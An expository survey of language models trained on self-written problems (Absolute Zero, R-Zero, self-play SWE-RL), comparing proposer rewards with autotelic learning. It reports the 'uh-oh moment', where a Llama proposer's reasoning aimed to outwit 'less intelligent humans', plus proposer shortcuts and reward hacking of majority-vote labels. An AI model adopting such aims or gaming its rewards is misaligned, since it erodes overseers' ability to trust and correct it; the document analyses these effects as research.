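# Language models that set their own problems: proposers rewarded for what a solver can learn, and whether they resemble autotelic learners

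## What a problem proposer is, and what an autotelic learner is

Since 2025, several research groups have trained language models on problems that a language model wrote. In systems such as Absolute Zero and R-Zero, a proposer writes problems, and a solver attempts them and trains on the results. The proposer and solver may be two models or the same model under different prompts. The proposer earns reward when the solver gets a problem right on some attempts and wrong on others, and earns nothing when the solver always succeeds or always fails.

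Researchers who study how children and robots develop call learners that set their own goals "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "end". A typical example is a child who decides to stack six blocks, tries, and sees for herself whether the tower stands. A proposer coupled to a solver looks a lot like that child. How far the similarity goes depends on the details of the training and on the definition of "autotelic".

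### Learning from answers that a program can mark

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that outputs that earned reward become more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward comes from a verifier, a program outside the model that checks whether an answer is correct. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an example. For a maths question, the model puts its final answer in a box, and a rule compares it with the known answer. For a programming question, a compiler runs the model's code against test cases. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each question. It did not use neural networks to judge reasoning, because a model in training tends to exploit such a judge's mistakes. During training, the model's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

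The update rule was Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) (there with a learned reward model doing the scoring). GRPO grades on a curve. The trainer samples a group of answers to one question, collects their rewards r, and gives answer i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

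Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The group's average reward replaces the second network that older methods needed to estimate how good an answer should be.

Suppose the group has eight answers, and each gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The solve rate is the share of answers that the verifier marks correct.

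| Right answers out of 8 | Solve rate p | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | p(1 − p) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | none in group | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none in group | 0 |

In the top and bottom rows, every answer's score equals the average, so the scores give no reason to make any answer more or less likely. The standard deviation is also zero, which makes the formula 0/0, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, but trainers treat the result as zero. The model therefore learns nothing from the eight right answers, however good they are. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes an exception for versions that add a penalty to keep the model close to a reference model, because that penalty can still change the model.

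This wastes training time. In *DAPO* (2025), a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University found that as their model improved, the share of questions it got right on every attempt kept growing, leaving fewer useful questions in each batch. They therefore kept sampling questions, discarding any with a solve rate of 0 or 1, until the batch was full. This was the last in a series of changes, and it raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%.

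The probability that a group is uniform, with every attempt succeeding or every attempt failing, depends on the chance P that one attempt succeeds. For eight attempts it is P⁸ + (1 − P)⁸, a special case of a formula in *Goldilocks RL* (2026). This is under 1% at P = 0.5, 43% at 0.9 or 0.1, and 85% at 0.02. Whether a problem counts as too hard therefore depends partly on the number of attempts. With 64 attempts instead of eight, the probability at P = 0.02 drops to about 27%. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) builds on this by making more attempts at hard questions that the ByteDance filter would discard. It warns that filtering at a fixed group size narrows training to problems of middling difficulty.

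So a trainer wants problems that the solver solves sometimes, but it is less clear whether it should want problems solved *half* the time. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) links improvement to p(1 − p), the quantity in the table's last column, which they and others call learnability. For one small update, the expected gain is proportional to the squared size of the gradient. Under an assumption about which terms are uncorrelated, *LILO* shows that this size is at most p(1 − p) times another factor, for several common algorithms. Because this is an upper bound, low learnability rules out a large gain, but high learnability doesn't guarantee one. In the abstract of the conference version, Foster and colleagues write of proving that the method "maximises the expected improvement", which is a stronger claim than the bound supports.

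GRPO itself is an exception because, as Foster and colleagues point out, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the dependence on p(1 − p). In each of the table's three mixed rows, the squares of the eight advantages add up to eight. Under GRPO, then, there is a strong theoretical reason to avoid solve rates of 0 and 1, and a weaker one to aim for the exact middle, where groups are less likely to be uniform.

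Training on questions of intermediate difficulty still helped modestly in the experiments. At each step, Foster and colleagues drew a pool of questions, usually four times the batch size, and trained on the ones with the highest p(1 − p). Test accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 19.1% to 21.8% with one algorithm, and a GRPO run on a larger mixed dataset rose from 35.5% to 37.1%. Training reached the baseline's best score in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps, though in the smaller set-ups each step needed about four times the sampling. Training on highly learnable questions did not always raise test performance, which they attribute partly to the gap between doing well on training questions and doing well on new ones.

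The problems at the edge of a model's ability get harder as the model improves. *Frontier Learning* (2026) selects difficulty levels near this edge. In 200 training steps on two arithmetic tasks, the gains were mostly at easy and medium levels. Over 500 steps, accuracy on harder tasks also rose substantially.

### From choosing problems to writing them

Training this way gradually uses up the learnable problems in a fixed set. Foster and colleagues found that learnable questions became harder to find as training went on. On a set of grade-school maths problems where the model neared 95% accuracy, they had to double the size of the pool. People can write harder problems, but that costs money. The alternative is to have a machine write them, an idea that predates its use with language models.

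Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, gave a single simulated agent two controllers, Alice and Bob, with separate parameters. Alice acts for a while and then stops. Bob must then either undo what she did or, after the environment is reset, repeat it. Bob's reward falls as the time he takes, t_B, increases. Alice's reward is proportional to max(0, t_B − t_A), where t_A is the time she took. If Alice takes 5 steps and Bob takes 12, Alice earns 7 units. If Bob also takes 5, she earns nothing.

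The scheme differs from the later language-model systems in giving Alice a high reward when Bob fails outright. The rules then set t_B to the time left in the episode after her turn. With a limit of 30 steps and a 5-step task, Alice collects 20 units, more than she would if Bob completed the task sooner. The scheme still works for two reasons. Her own steps reduce her reward, so her best policy is to find the simplest task that Bob cannot yet do. She also sets a task only by doing it, and in the reset version her run shows that the task has a solution. A language model can write a maths problem without showing that it has one.

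Results in small environments were encouraging. In a corridor of 25 positions, an Alice who moved at random helped Bob at first but later held him back, because he never saw a long journey. A trained Alice set easy tasks first and then harder ones, and Bob ended up doing as well as an agent trained with a standard method that rewards visits to rarely seen places. In a maze with a locked door and a light switch, an agent that practised with Alice learned an externally set task much sooner than one trained on that task alone.

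In *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022) brought problem-writing to language models by having them write programming puzzles. A puzzle is a Python function f that checks a candidate answer, and a solution is a function g whose output makes f return True. In one machine-written puzzle, the answer is the number that gives 174,653 when 50,000 is added to it.

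The loop had four steps. First, the researchers gave the model a sample of human-written puzzles, and it continued the list with new ones. A filter then removed duplicates, broken code and puzzles with trivial answers, which together made up about half of the output. Next, the model made 128 attempts at each remaining puzzle, and the researchers ran every attempt in a Python interpreter and kept up to eight correct solutions per puzzle. Finally, they fine-tuned the model on these puzzle-solution pairs.

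The test set was 228 held-out puzzles written by humans, with 100 attempts allowed at each. GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, solved 7.5% before fine-tuning and 20.6% after training on a million puzzle-solution pairs it had generated itself. Training on pairs from Codex, a stronger OpenAI model, raised the score to 38.2%. Without the interpreter's check on the Codex pairs, the score was only 21.5%, so much of the benefit came from the verifier rather than the stronger model's writing.

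Haluptzok and colleagues prompted their proposer for puzzles resembling the human-written ones and did not reward it for difficulty. They doubted that hard puzzles would help if they came from a very different distribution. Absolute Zero, R-Zero and their successors combine the two lines of work. Their proposers write in text or code and train on a learnability reward, which is computed from the solver's solve rate.

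### Learners that set their own goals

Sukhbaatar and colleagues named a 2013 robotics system by Baranes and Oudeyer as the closest predecessor to their work. In that system, one part proposes tasks and another learns to complete them. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer's group at Inria, the French computing institute, gave "autotelic" its technical meaning in machine learning. Problem proposers and autotelic learners therefore share some ancestry.

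Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define autotelic agents as ones "intrinsically motivated to represent, generate, pursue and master their own goals". They define a goal as a compact description paired with a goal-achievement function, which measures progress towards the goal. If the goal is to put a block at a certain spot, the spot's coordinates are the description, and the distance between the block and the spot measures progress. A programming puzzle fits this definition well, since the text of f describes the goal and running f tests whether a solver has reached it.

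An agent of this kind may have to learn four things: how to encode goals, which encodings are valid goals, which goal to try next, and how to tell when it has succeeded. The survey calls an agent autotelic if it selects its own goals, even when engineers have supplied everything else, as they have in most of the systems surveyed. The few that also learn their own measure of success count as "complete" autotelic algorithms.

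The criteria for an autotelic learner are loose enough that whether a system qualifies can depend on what one counts as part of the agent. At the start of each episode, a mechanism in Agent57, a game-playing system, picks how heavily to weigh exploration against score. Agent57's designers did not describe this in terms of goals. Colas and colleagues observe that Agent57 becomes autotelic if one counts the mechanism as part of the agent and the weighting as a goal. They similarly list Alice and Bob among methods by which an agent selects goals of intermediate difficulty.

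*Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021) puts more weight on where the feedback comes from. It describes an autotelic agent as one that sets its own goals and learns to achieve them from its own learning signals. A pupil who picks her own exercises but needs a teacher to mark them would meet the survey's minimum but not fit this description.

### Interest as learning progress

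Goal-setting alone does not explain why a learner chooses one goal over another. Sigaud and colleagues write that children may give each possible goal a value of interest that changes over time. In older work in psychology, Daniel Berlyne tied interest to intermediate novelty, and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi tied it to challenges just above a person's current skill. A learnability reward similarly favors problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for the solver.

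*Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) compares two kinds of curious robot. Both contain a module that predicts the consequences of the robot's actions and another that predicts how wrong those predictions will be. The first kind chooses actions with the largest expected error, and can get stuck on events it will never learn to predict. The second, which Oudeyer's group chose, takes the actions it expects to reduce its error most. Its internal reward is positive while its predictions are improving and negative while they are getting worse.

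That fall in error is learning progress, the measured improvement of a learner over time rather than its success rate at one moment. Colas and colleagues trace its use as a motivation for machines to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber in the 1990s, at first as progress in prediction. From 2007, Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan proposed instead rewarding progress in competence, the ability to reach goals. Interest here means attraction to activities where learning progress is high, whether or not the learner feels anything.

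Learning progress is different from difficulty. Suppose a solver now gets half of its geometry problems and half of its number puzzles right, while a month ago it got 20% of the geometry problems and the same 50% of the puzzles right. Any reward that depends only on the current solve rate values the two equally. A learner that follows learning progress practices geometry until it stops improving.

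*Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) describes a robot that behaves this way. The robot is surrounded by objects, some of which it can never control. One object is a ball out of its reach, which it can move only by pushing a joystick that drives a toy crane. If the robot were rewarded only for moving the ball, almost every reward would be zero. GRPO has the same problem when every answer in a group is wrong. Instead, the robot generated goals for its hand and for every object, and spent its time on those where it was making the most progress. It practised with its hand first, hit the joystick by accident, began practising with the joystick, discovered the crane, and was moving the ball within a few hours.

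Some evidence suggests that people work like this. Oudeyer cites a finding that adults who could choose freely among tasks settled on ones slightly beyond their skill, but a preference for moderate difficulty would explain that equally well. Better evidence for the role of learning progress comes from 17-month-old infants, who attended more to learnable patterns in an artificial language than to unlearnable ones.

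### Criteria for comparing the two

These definitions yield five questions to put to any system with a proposer.

1. Does the learner generate or select its own goals? Selecting from a menu that engineers wrote meets the survey's minimum; inventing goals outside the menu is a stronger form.
2. Does it pursue the goals it sets? When one component sets a goal and another pursues it, the answer depends on whether the two make up one agent.
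3. Does it judge its own success? The judge might be a fixed external program, the learner's own answers, or a measure that the learner has acquired.
4. Does learning progress guide its choice of goals? A preference for a 50% solve rate is not enough, since the learner must respond to change over time.
5. Does it learn how to represent goals, so that the range of goals open to it can grow?

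## Absolute Zero: problems checked by running code

Haluptzok and colleagues' model wrote puzzles in imitation of human ones and got no reward for making them difficult. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) dropped the human puzzles and added a reward. Its system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR), uses one language model as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes small Python programs, which become problems for the solver to answer. A Python interpreter computes the correct answers and checks the solver's answers against them.

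The "zero" in the name means that the researchers gave AZR no questions or answers to train on. They supplied a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say that the model could have started without it. AZR does start from a model already trained on a vast amount of human text and code, and people wrote the prompts that tell it what sort of program to produce.

### One training step

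Every AZR problem starts as a triplet: a program, an input, and the output the program returns for that input. Hiding one of the three gives a problem. In a *deduction* problem, the solver predicts the output. In an *abduction* problem, it finds an input that would produce the output. In an *induction* problem, it writes the program.

Before training, the model writes 256 triplets to fill a buffer of past problems. Each of the 500 training steps then goes as follows.

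1. **Propose.** For a deduction or abduction problem, the trainer draws six past triplets at random from the buffer and shows them to the model, with an instruction to write something different. The model writes a new program and one input. For an induction problem, the trainer draws one past program, and the model writes ten inputs for it and a short message about what it does.
2. **Check.** Python runs each program on its input and records the output. The trainer throws out proposals that fail the validity checks and adds the rest to the buffer, whatever reward they go on to earn.
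3. **Estimate difficulty.** The model makes eight attempts at each new problem, and the solve rate determines the proposer's reward.
4. **Solve.** The model answers 64 problems of each type, and Python marks the answers. If the proposer has written too few valid problems, the trainer makes up the number with old ones from the buffer.
5. **Update.** The trainer adjusts the model's weights using the rewards from both roles at once.

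That makes 192 proposals per step, or up to 96,000 over a full run.

The update compares each reward with an average, as GRPO does, but not with an average over several answers to the same problem. AZR uses one answer per problem for the update, so it compares each response with others in the batch that have the same role and problem type. Two roles and three types give six separate averages, or baselines:

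A = (r − mean reward for that role and type) / (standard deviation for that role and type).

A single baseline would mix rewards that are not comparable. Suppose proposals average 0.3 and answers average 0.7. A proposal that earned 0.4 would fall below the overall average of 0.5, and training would discourage it, even though it was better than the average proposal.

With these baselines, a right answer can have a positive advantage even if the solver always gets that problem right, whereas under GRPO its advantage would be zero. The model still learns nothing from such a problem on average, because when every possible answer earns the same reward, the updates towards different answers cancel out. So the reason to avoid problems with a solve rate of 0 or 1 is the same in AZR as under GRPO.

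### One program, three problems

Suppose the proposer writes this program and chooses [3, 4, 5] as the input:

```python
def f(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 1:
            total = total + n
        else:
            total = total * 2
    return total
```

The program adds each odd number to a running total and doubles the total for each even number. For [3, 4, 5], the total goes from 3 to 6 to 11, so the output is 11.

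| Problem type | What the solver sees | What it must give | How Python marks it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deduction | The program and [3, 4, 5] | The output | Compares the answer with 11 |
| Abduction | The program and 11 | An input that gives 11 | Runs the program on the answer and compares the result with 11 |
| Induction | Five input-output pairs and a message | A program | Runs the solver's program on pairs it has not seen |

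Unlike the deduction problem, the abduction problem has many right answers. The solver could answer [3, 4, 5] or the one-item list [11], and either passes the Python check. In an example that Zhao and colleagues print, the solver traced several candidate lists in writing until it found one that produced the required output. Its list differed from the proposer's but still counted as correct.

Induction is harder to set fairly, because infinitely many programs fit any handful of examples. Suppose the solver sees these five pairs: [1] gives 1, [1, 2] gives 2, [1, 2, 2] gives 4, [3, 5] gives 8, and [5, 4] gives 10. A program that adds up the odd numbers and then doubles the sum once for every even number would fit them all, but for [3, 4, 5] it would return 16 instead of 11. Testing on hidden pairs catches both this mistake and programs that merely list the visible answers. The proposer also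 writes a message to narrow the choice. Here the proposer might tell the solver to work from left to right and keep a running total.

All three types seem to contribute. Using a 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers trained versions with some types removed and compared their average scores on coding and maths tests. The full system scored 46.8, a version without induction 43.8, and one with deduction alone 43.3. Showing the proposer a fixed prompt instead of past problems also reduced the score to 43.8, perhaps because the problems became less varied. (Leaving the proposer untrained cost only 1.4 points.)

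### What the checks guarantee

A proposal has to pass three checks. First, the program must run without an error and return something. Second, it must not use any banned Python modules. Some of these, such as `subprocess`, could let a program interfere with the computer it runs on. Others, such as `random`, `time` and `datetime`, could make its output change from one run to the next. Third, the program must give the same output when Python runs it twice on the same input.

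The researchers ran each program only twice to save computing time. A program that returned one of two values at random would pass half the time, though the ban on `random` makes such a program harder to write. *Survive or Collapse* (2026), a later study of similar loops, calls the filter a data gate because it controls which problems enter the training pool.

Every problem that passes the checks has a known answer. For deduction, Python has already computed the output. For abduction, the proposer's own input is a solution, and for induction, the program drawn from the buffer is a solution. Sukhbaatar and colleagues' method gave a similar guarantee, because Alice carried out each task before setting it for Bob.

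A problem with a correct answer can still be a poor one. As an example of an abduction proposal, Zhao and colleagues print a long program for rebuilding a matrix from a jumbled list. The model's reasoning before the program includes a call for "deep algorithmic reasoning", but the program uses only the length of the list, not its items. Any list of 20 items gives the output shown in the paper, so a solver that noticed this could answer with 20 zeros. The program looks much more complicated than the problem it poses, though one example can't establish how common such programs are.

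The researchers also saw shortcuts in other designs they tried. To make programs build on one another, they asked the proposer to write a new function f that used an earlier function g. The model often wrote an f that just returned g's result, which made the problem no harder. The researchers dropped the idea, though they suggest that a stricter reward might have made it work.

Some programs gave away part of the answer in comments or in variables defined outside the main function. Performance fell when either was removed, although removing them should have made the problems harder. The comments may have been hints that let the solver handle otherwise impossible problems. For the variables, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the solver may still learn from reasoning its way to an answer it can see. They left both in. Someone looking for clean problems would probably have removed them, so how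 good a problem looks is not a reliable guide to its value in training.

### The reward favors problems the solver rarely gets right

Let s be the solve rate over the solver's n attempts. The proposer's reward is

r = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and r = 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

A proposal that breaks the required format or fails the validity checks gets a reward of −1. A solver's answer gets 1 if it is right, −0.5 if it is wrong but properly formatted, and −1 if it breaks the format. A valid but useless problem gets 0, so the proposer can gain as much by making its programs valid as by perfecting their difficulty.

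Zhao and colleagues write that problems of "moderate difficulty" earn the most, but their formula gives the highest reward to problems with the lowest success rate above zero. With eight attempts, a problem that the solver gets right once earns 0.875, one it gets right four times earns 0.5, and one it gets right seven times earns 0.125.

But the proposer cannot safely aim for exactly one success in eight. Each problem has some true probability p that an attempt succeeds, and the solve rate is only an estimate of it. If p is very low, all eight attempts will probably fail, and the reward will be zero. What matters over many problems is the expected reward for a given p, which takes three steps to work out:

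1. Ignore the special cases for a moment and let the reward always be 1 − s. The average of s is p, so the expected reward is 1 − p.
2. When every attempt succeeds, 1 − s is already 0, so that special case changes nothing.
3. When every attempt fails, 1 − s would be 1, but the actual reward is 0. This happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so subtract that amount.

The result is

E[r] = (1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ.

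AZR's list of settings gives n = 8.

| True solve probability p | Chance that all 8 attempts fail | Expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 85% | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 43% | 0.47 |
| 0.26 | 9% | 0.65 |
| 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | under 0.1% | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | under 0.1% | 0.10 |

If q = 1 − p, the expected reward is q − qⁿ. It peaks where its slope is zero, which is when nqⁿ⁻¹ = 1, or q = n^(−1/(n−1)). For n = 8, q is about 0.74, so the proposer does best with problems that the solver gets right about 26% of the time, which earn an expected reward of about 0.65. In practice, the reward therefore favors roughly moderate difficulty, but on the hard side. A problem that the solver gets right 11% of the time earns the proposer about the same expected reward as one that it gets right half the time.

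The solve rate at which the expected reward peaks depends on the number of attempts. With two attempts, the expected reward is p(1 − p), which Foster and colleagues call learnability, and it peaks at 0.5. With 64 attempts, the peak falls to about 0.06. Measuring the solve rate more accurately would therefore push the proposer towards problems that the solver almost never gets right. With eight attempts, only the risk that the solver will fail all of them keeps the proposer away from such problems.

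Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, ran AZR's code with a reward that peaks at 0.5, and final validation accuracy dropped by 2%. Such a small difference in one system gives no reason to think that the exact position of the peak matters much.

Other groups have used the original formula, which *CompassPlay* (2026) describes as "a common difficulty reward". The formula partly sets the two roles' rewards against each other. As the solve rate rises from one success in eight, the solver's average reward rises and the proposer's falls. Zhao and colleagues saw signs of this during training, when one role's reward often rose as the other's fell. Because both roles share the same weights, a single model is learning both to solve problems and to write problems that it will usually fail to solve.

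The proposer wrote harder problems as training went on. Chae and colleagues found this by having fixed models attempt 800 deduction problems, taken from different points in a training run, eight times each. Zhao and colleagues found that the programs also became more complex and more varied, although the reward measured neither. Adding rewards for complexity and variety hardly changed performance.

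The abstract of *Absolute Zero*, a 2025 paper from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, describes a model that proposes tasks to "maximize its own learning progress". The reward depends only on the current solve rate, so it does not measure learning progress in Oudeyer and colleagues' sense.

### Results

The researchers tested AZR on three sets of programming problems and six sets of maths problems, all written by people. They averaged the scores within each subject, then averaged the two results. Most of their starting models came from Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Coder versions had extra training on code. In the table, the averages for the plain 14B model are calculated from its individual test scores.

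| Starting model | Parameters | Average before | Average after | Gain | Coding gain | Maths gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 Coder | 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder | 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder | 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 | 3.6 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 39.8 | 46.8 | 7.0 | 3.2 | 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 42.1 | 50.1 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 13.3 |
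| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

(The paper's own results table prints gains of 10.5 and 13.5 for the two larger Coder models. Its before-and-after scores give 10.2 and 13.2, as the text of the paper has it.)

The 7B Coder model scored 50.4, 1.8 points higher than the best comparison model, which was trained on 57,000 human-curated examples. AZR led because it was good at both maths and coding. In maths it averaged 39.1, and several models trained on human-written maths problems did better, the best scoring 45.8. In coding it led by only 0.3 points. The plain 7B model ended at 46.8, almost the same as the 46.7 of Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version, which was trained on more than a million examples.

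Maths improved more than coding, which is surprising because every training problem was about code. Zhao and colleagues compare AZR's maths gains of 10.9 and 15.2 points with an average of 0.65 for six other models trained on code. This comparison overstates AZR's advantage, because four of the six began as instruction-tuned models that already averaged 37.0 in maths and so had less room to improve. The other two began from the same 7B Coder model as AZR and gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, less than a third of AZR's 15.2.

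Some of the maths tests are also very small. AIME has 30 questions a year, so the 7B Coder model's rise from 6.7% to 20% on the 2024 paper means six right answers instead of two. The larger MATH500 test, on which the same model rose from 54.0% to 72.6%, is better evidence.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that larger models gain more. The trend is clear among the Coder models, but the 14B version had an unusually low starting score in maths, 20.2 against 23.9 for the 7B version, so it had more room to improve. For the plain models, doubling the size raised the gain only from 7.0 to 8.0 points. On the Llama model, AZR gained slightly less than the 4.5 points gained by ordinary reinforcement learning on human-written maths problems.

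A model's score can rise without the model becoming able to solve problems it could not solve before. Chae and colleagues tested for this by allowing multiple attempts per problem and counting a success if any attempt was right. Their AZR models beat the starting models with few attempts, but the starting models did better with many, though that difference was not statistically significant. This fits the view that AZR mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Chae and colleagues argue that it cannot do more than that, because training only reinforces answers the model already has some chance of producing. They tested only the 3B and 7B Coder models.

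### The "uh-oh moment"

At step 132 of the Llama run, the model was preparing to write a deduction problem or something similar. In its reasoning, it called for an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted Python function" that would baffle other machine-learning models. It wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

Zhao and colleagues called this the "uh-oh moment". They saw several worrying passages from the Llama model, and concluded that a system still needs human oversight even if it can train without human-written problems.

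Much of the passage follows from the proposer's prompt, which asks for a difficult program and describes the problem as an IQ test for a "test subject". The remark about less intelligent humans is not in the prompt, but one passage is weak evidence that the model had acquired a lasting aim of outwitting people. The more practical concern is that a run like this produces tens of thousands of proposals, and nobody is likely to read most of them.

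### Larger models

These are very small models by 2026 standards. The largest has 14 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an open model from 2025 that writes formal proofs, has 671 billion. Small models can still do well in a narrow field. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) trained the 7B version of that prover at length on problems from a proposer, after which it solved more problems than the 671B version could with four attempts at each.

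The largest documented run with AZR's reward appears to be at Meta, where Wei, Sun and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model, typically using 512 high-end Nvidia H100 processors per run (*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, 2025). The model works on real software projects. As proposer, it introduces a bug by deleting code or undoing a past change, then weakens the project's tests so that they no longer catch the bug. As solver, it sees the tests the repaired program must pass and tries to fix the code.

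A bug that fails the validity checks gets −1. A bug that the solver always or never fixes gets −0.8, and any other gets 1 − 1.8s. This is AZR's reward multiplied by 1.8 and lowered by 0.8, so it peaks at the same solve probability. Wei and colleagues also point out that a proposer cannot aim for an arbitrarily low solve rate when there are only eight attempts. They put the best solve probability at around 0.2, close to the 0.26 that the formula gives.

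The training raised the model's scores by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two sets of real software issues. Throughout training, the model scored higher than a version trained on human-written issues and tests. So a loop with this reward can work on a model more than twice the size of the largest AZR, and on more realistic tasks. But the proposer could draw on real codebases, which AZR's could not, and the result does not show how well AZR's original recipe would work at that size.

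Zhao later worked on *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which uses a different reward at a similar scale. A model with up to 30 billion parameters writes interactive environments, such as multi-turn word games, along with a hint for each. The proposer's reward is the difference between the solver's results with and without the hint, so an environment that the solver cannot handle even with help earns nothing. At the largest size, the trained model scored an average of 5.3 points higher on eight tests than the best model trained on a fixed set of environments.

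Wei and colleagues gave their proposer real software partly because they doubt how much a model can learn from an interpreter. They argue that a person with nothing but Python to experiment on could learn every detail of the language but little of the knowledge that has gone into real programs. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *INFUSER* that AZR's method is also limited to fields such as code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

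## R-Zero: problems labelled by the solver's majority vote

A Python interpreter can compute what a program returns, but no comparable tool can answer a maths question written in ordinary words. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead has the solver answer each question several times and treats its most frequent answer as correct, a majority-vote label.

R-Zero starts with two copies of one model, a proposer and a solver, and trains them in turn, keeping one frozen while the other learns.

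### One round of training

1. **Train the proposer.** The prompt asks for a new competition problem from any field of mathematics, hard enough that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve it. The frozen solver answers each question ten times, and the most frequent answer becomes the label. The proposer's reward depends on how many of the ten answers match it. This phase lasts five GRPO updates.
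2. **Build a training set.** The proposer, now frozen, writes 8,000 candidate questions. The solver again answers each one ten times, and the trainer keeps a question only if between three and seven answers match the label.
3. **Train the solver.** Over 15 GRPO updates, the solver earns 1 for an answer that matches the stored label and 0 for any other.

The main results are from models trained for three rounds, which total 15 updates of the proposer and 45 of the solver. The proposer is also prompted to give a final answer to its own question, but the trainer does not use that answer as the label.

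Using separate models as proposer and solver seems to help. When Huang and colleagues gave both roles to a single model, its maths average peaked at 47.3 after the first round, while the two-model version reached 49.1 after the third. The single model's labels were also less accurate from the start (63% against 71%). The researchers suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

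### What the proposer earns

Let p be the share of the ten answers that match the label. Before any penalty, the proposer's reward is

r = 1 − 2|p − 1/2|.

R-Zero's reward for the proposer equals 1 when half of the solver's answers match the majority vote, and it falls linearly on either side. Absolute Zero (Zhao and colleagues) uses 1 minus the solve rate, so the two formulas differ most on hard problems.

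| p | Absolute Zero's formula | R-Zero's formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

In Absolute Zero, p is the share of the solver's answers that are correct. In R-Zero, it is the share that match the most common answer, so it can never be zero. Absolute Zero gives the proposer nine times as much reward when p is 0.1 as when it is 0.9, while R-Zero gives the same reward for both. If the solver gives ten different answers to a problem, R-Zero still uses one of them as the label, so p is 0.1 and the proposer's reward is 0.2. Absolute Zero gives no reward for a problem that the solver always fails.

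R-Zero also penalizes repetition. The trainer compares each pair of questions in a batch using BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words two texts share. It then groups similar questions and reduces each question's reward by its group's share of the batch, with a minimum reward of zero. If 32 questions in a batch of 128 are near-copies of one another, each loses 0.25. Because BLEU compares wording rather than meaning, the penalty should catch questions that differ only in their numbers but could miss paraphrases. Without the penalty, the average maths score after one round was 2.3 points lower.

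Selvendran and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, write R-Zero's reward as min(p, 1 − p). That is half of the formula above, so it ranks questions in the same order but doubles the relative weight of the repetition penalty.

### Agreement is not correctness

Suppose the proposer asks how many positive whole numbers below 100 are divisible by 6 or by 8. There are 16 multiples of 6 and 12 multiples of 8, and four numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 16 + 12 − 4 = 24. A solver that mistakenly uses 48 instead of 24 as the smallest common multiple of 6 and 8 will subtract 2 instead of 4 and get 26.

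Suppose the correct answer is 24, but five of the solver's ten answers are 26, three are 24, and two are something else. The majority vote makes 26 the label, so p is 0.5 and the proposer earns the maximum reward, although the true solve rate is 0.3. The question passes the filter, and the solver then trains on it with a reward of 1 for answering 26 and 0 for answering 24.

*JURY-RL* (2026) objects that a majority-vote reward "conflates agreement with correctness" and warns that training can strengthen a false consensus. In R-Zero's first round, the labels matched GPT-4o's answers on 79% of 200 sampled questions, and this percentage fell in later rounds.

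Some rewards can be correct even when the label is wrong, so *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) measures the accuracy of labels and rewards separately. In the example above, the two answers that are neither 24 nor 26 rightly get 0, so two of the ten rewards are correct. If a wrong label had only three votes and the other seven answers were also wrong, seven rewards would be correct. The paper also treats a gap between the average vote-based reward and the average true reward as a sign of reward hacking, in which the model gets better at matching the vote without getting better at the task.

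The filter removes questions with only one or two matching answers. Huang and colleagues argue that very low agreement often means a question is ambiguous or its label is unreliable. The filter also removes questions with eight or more matching answers because the solver has less to learn from them, though their labels are probably the most reliable. As a result, the solver trains mostly on labels that are open to doubt.

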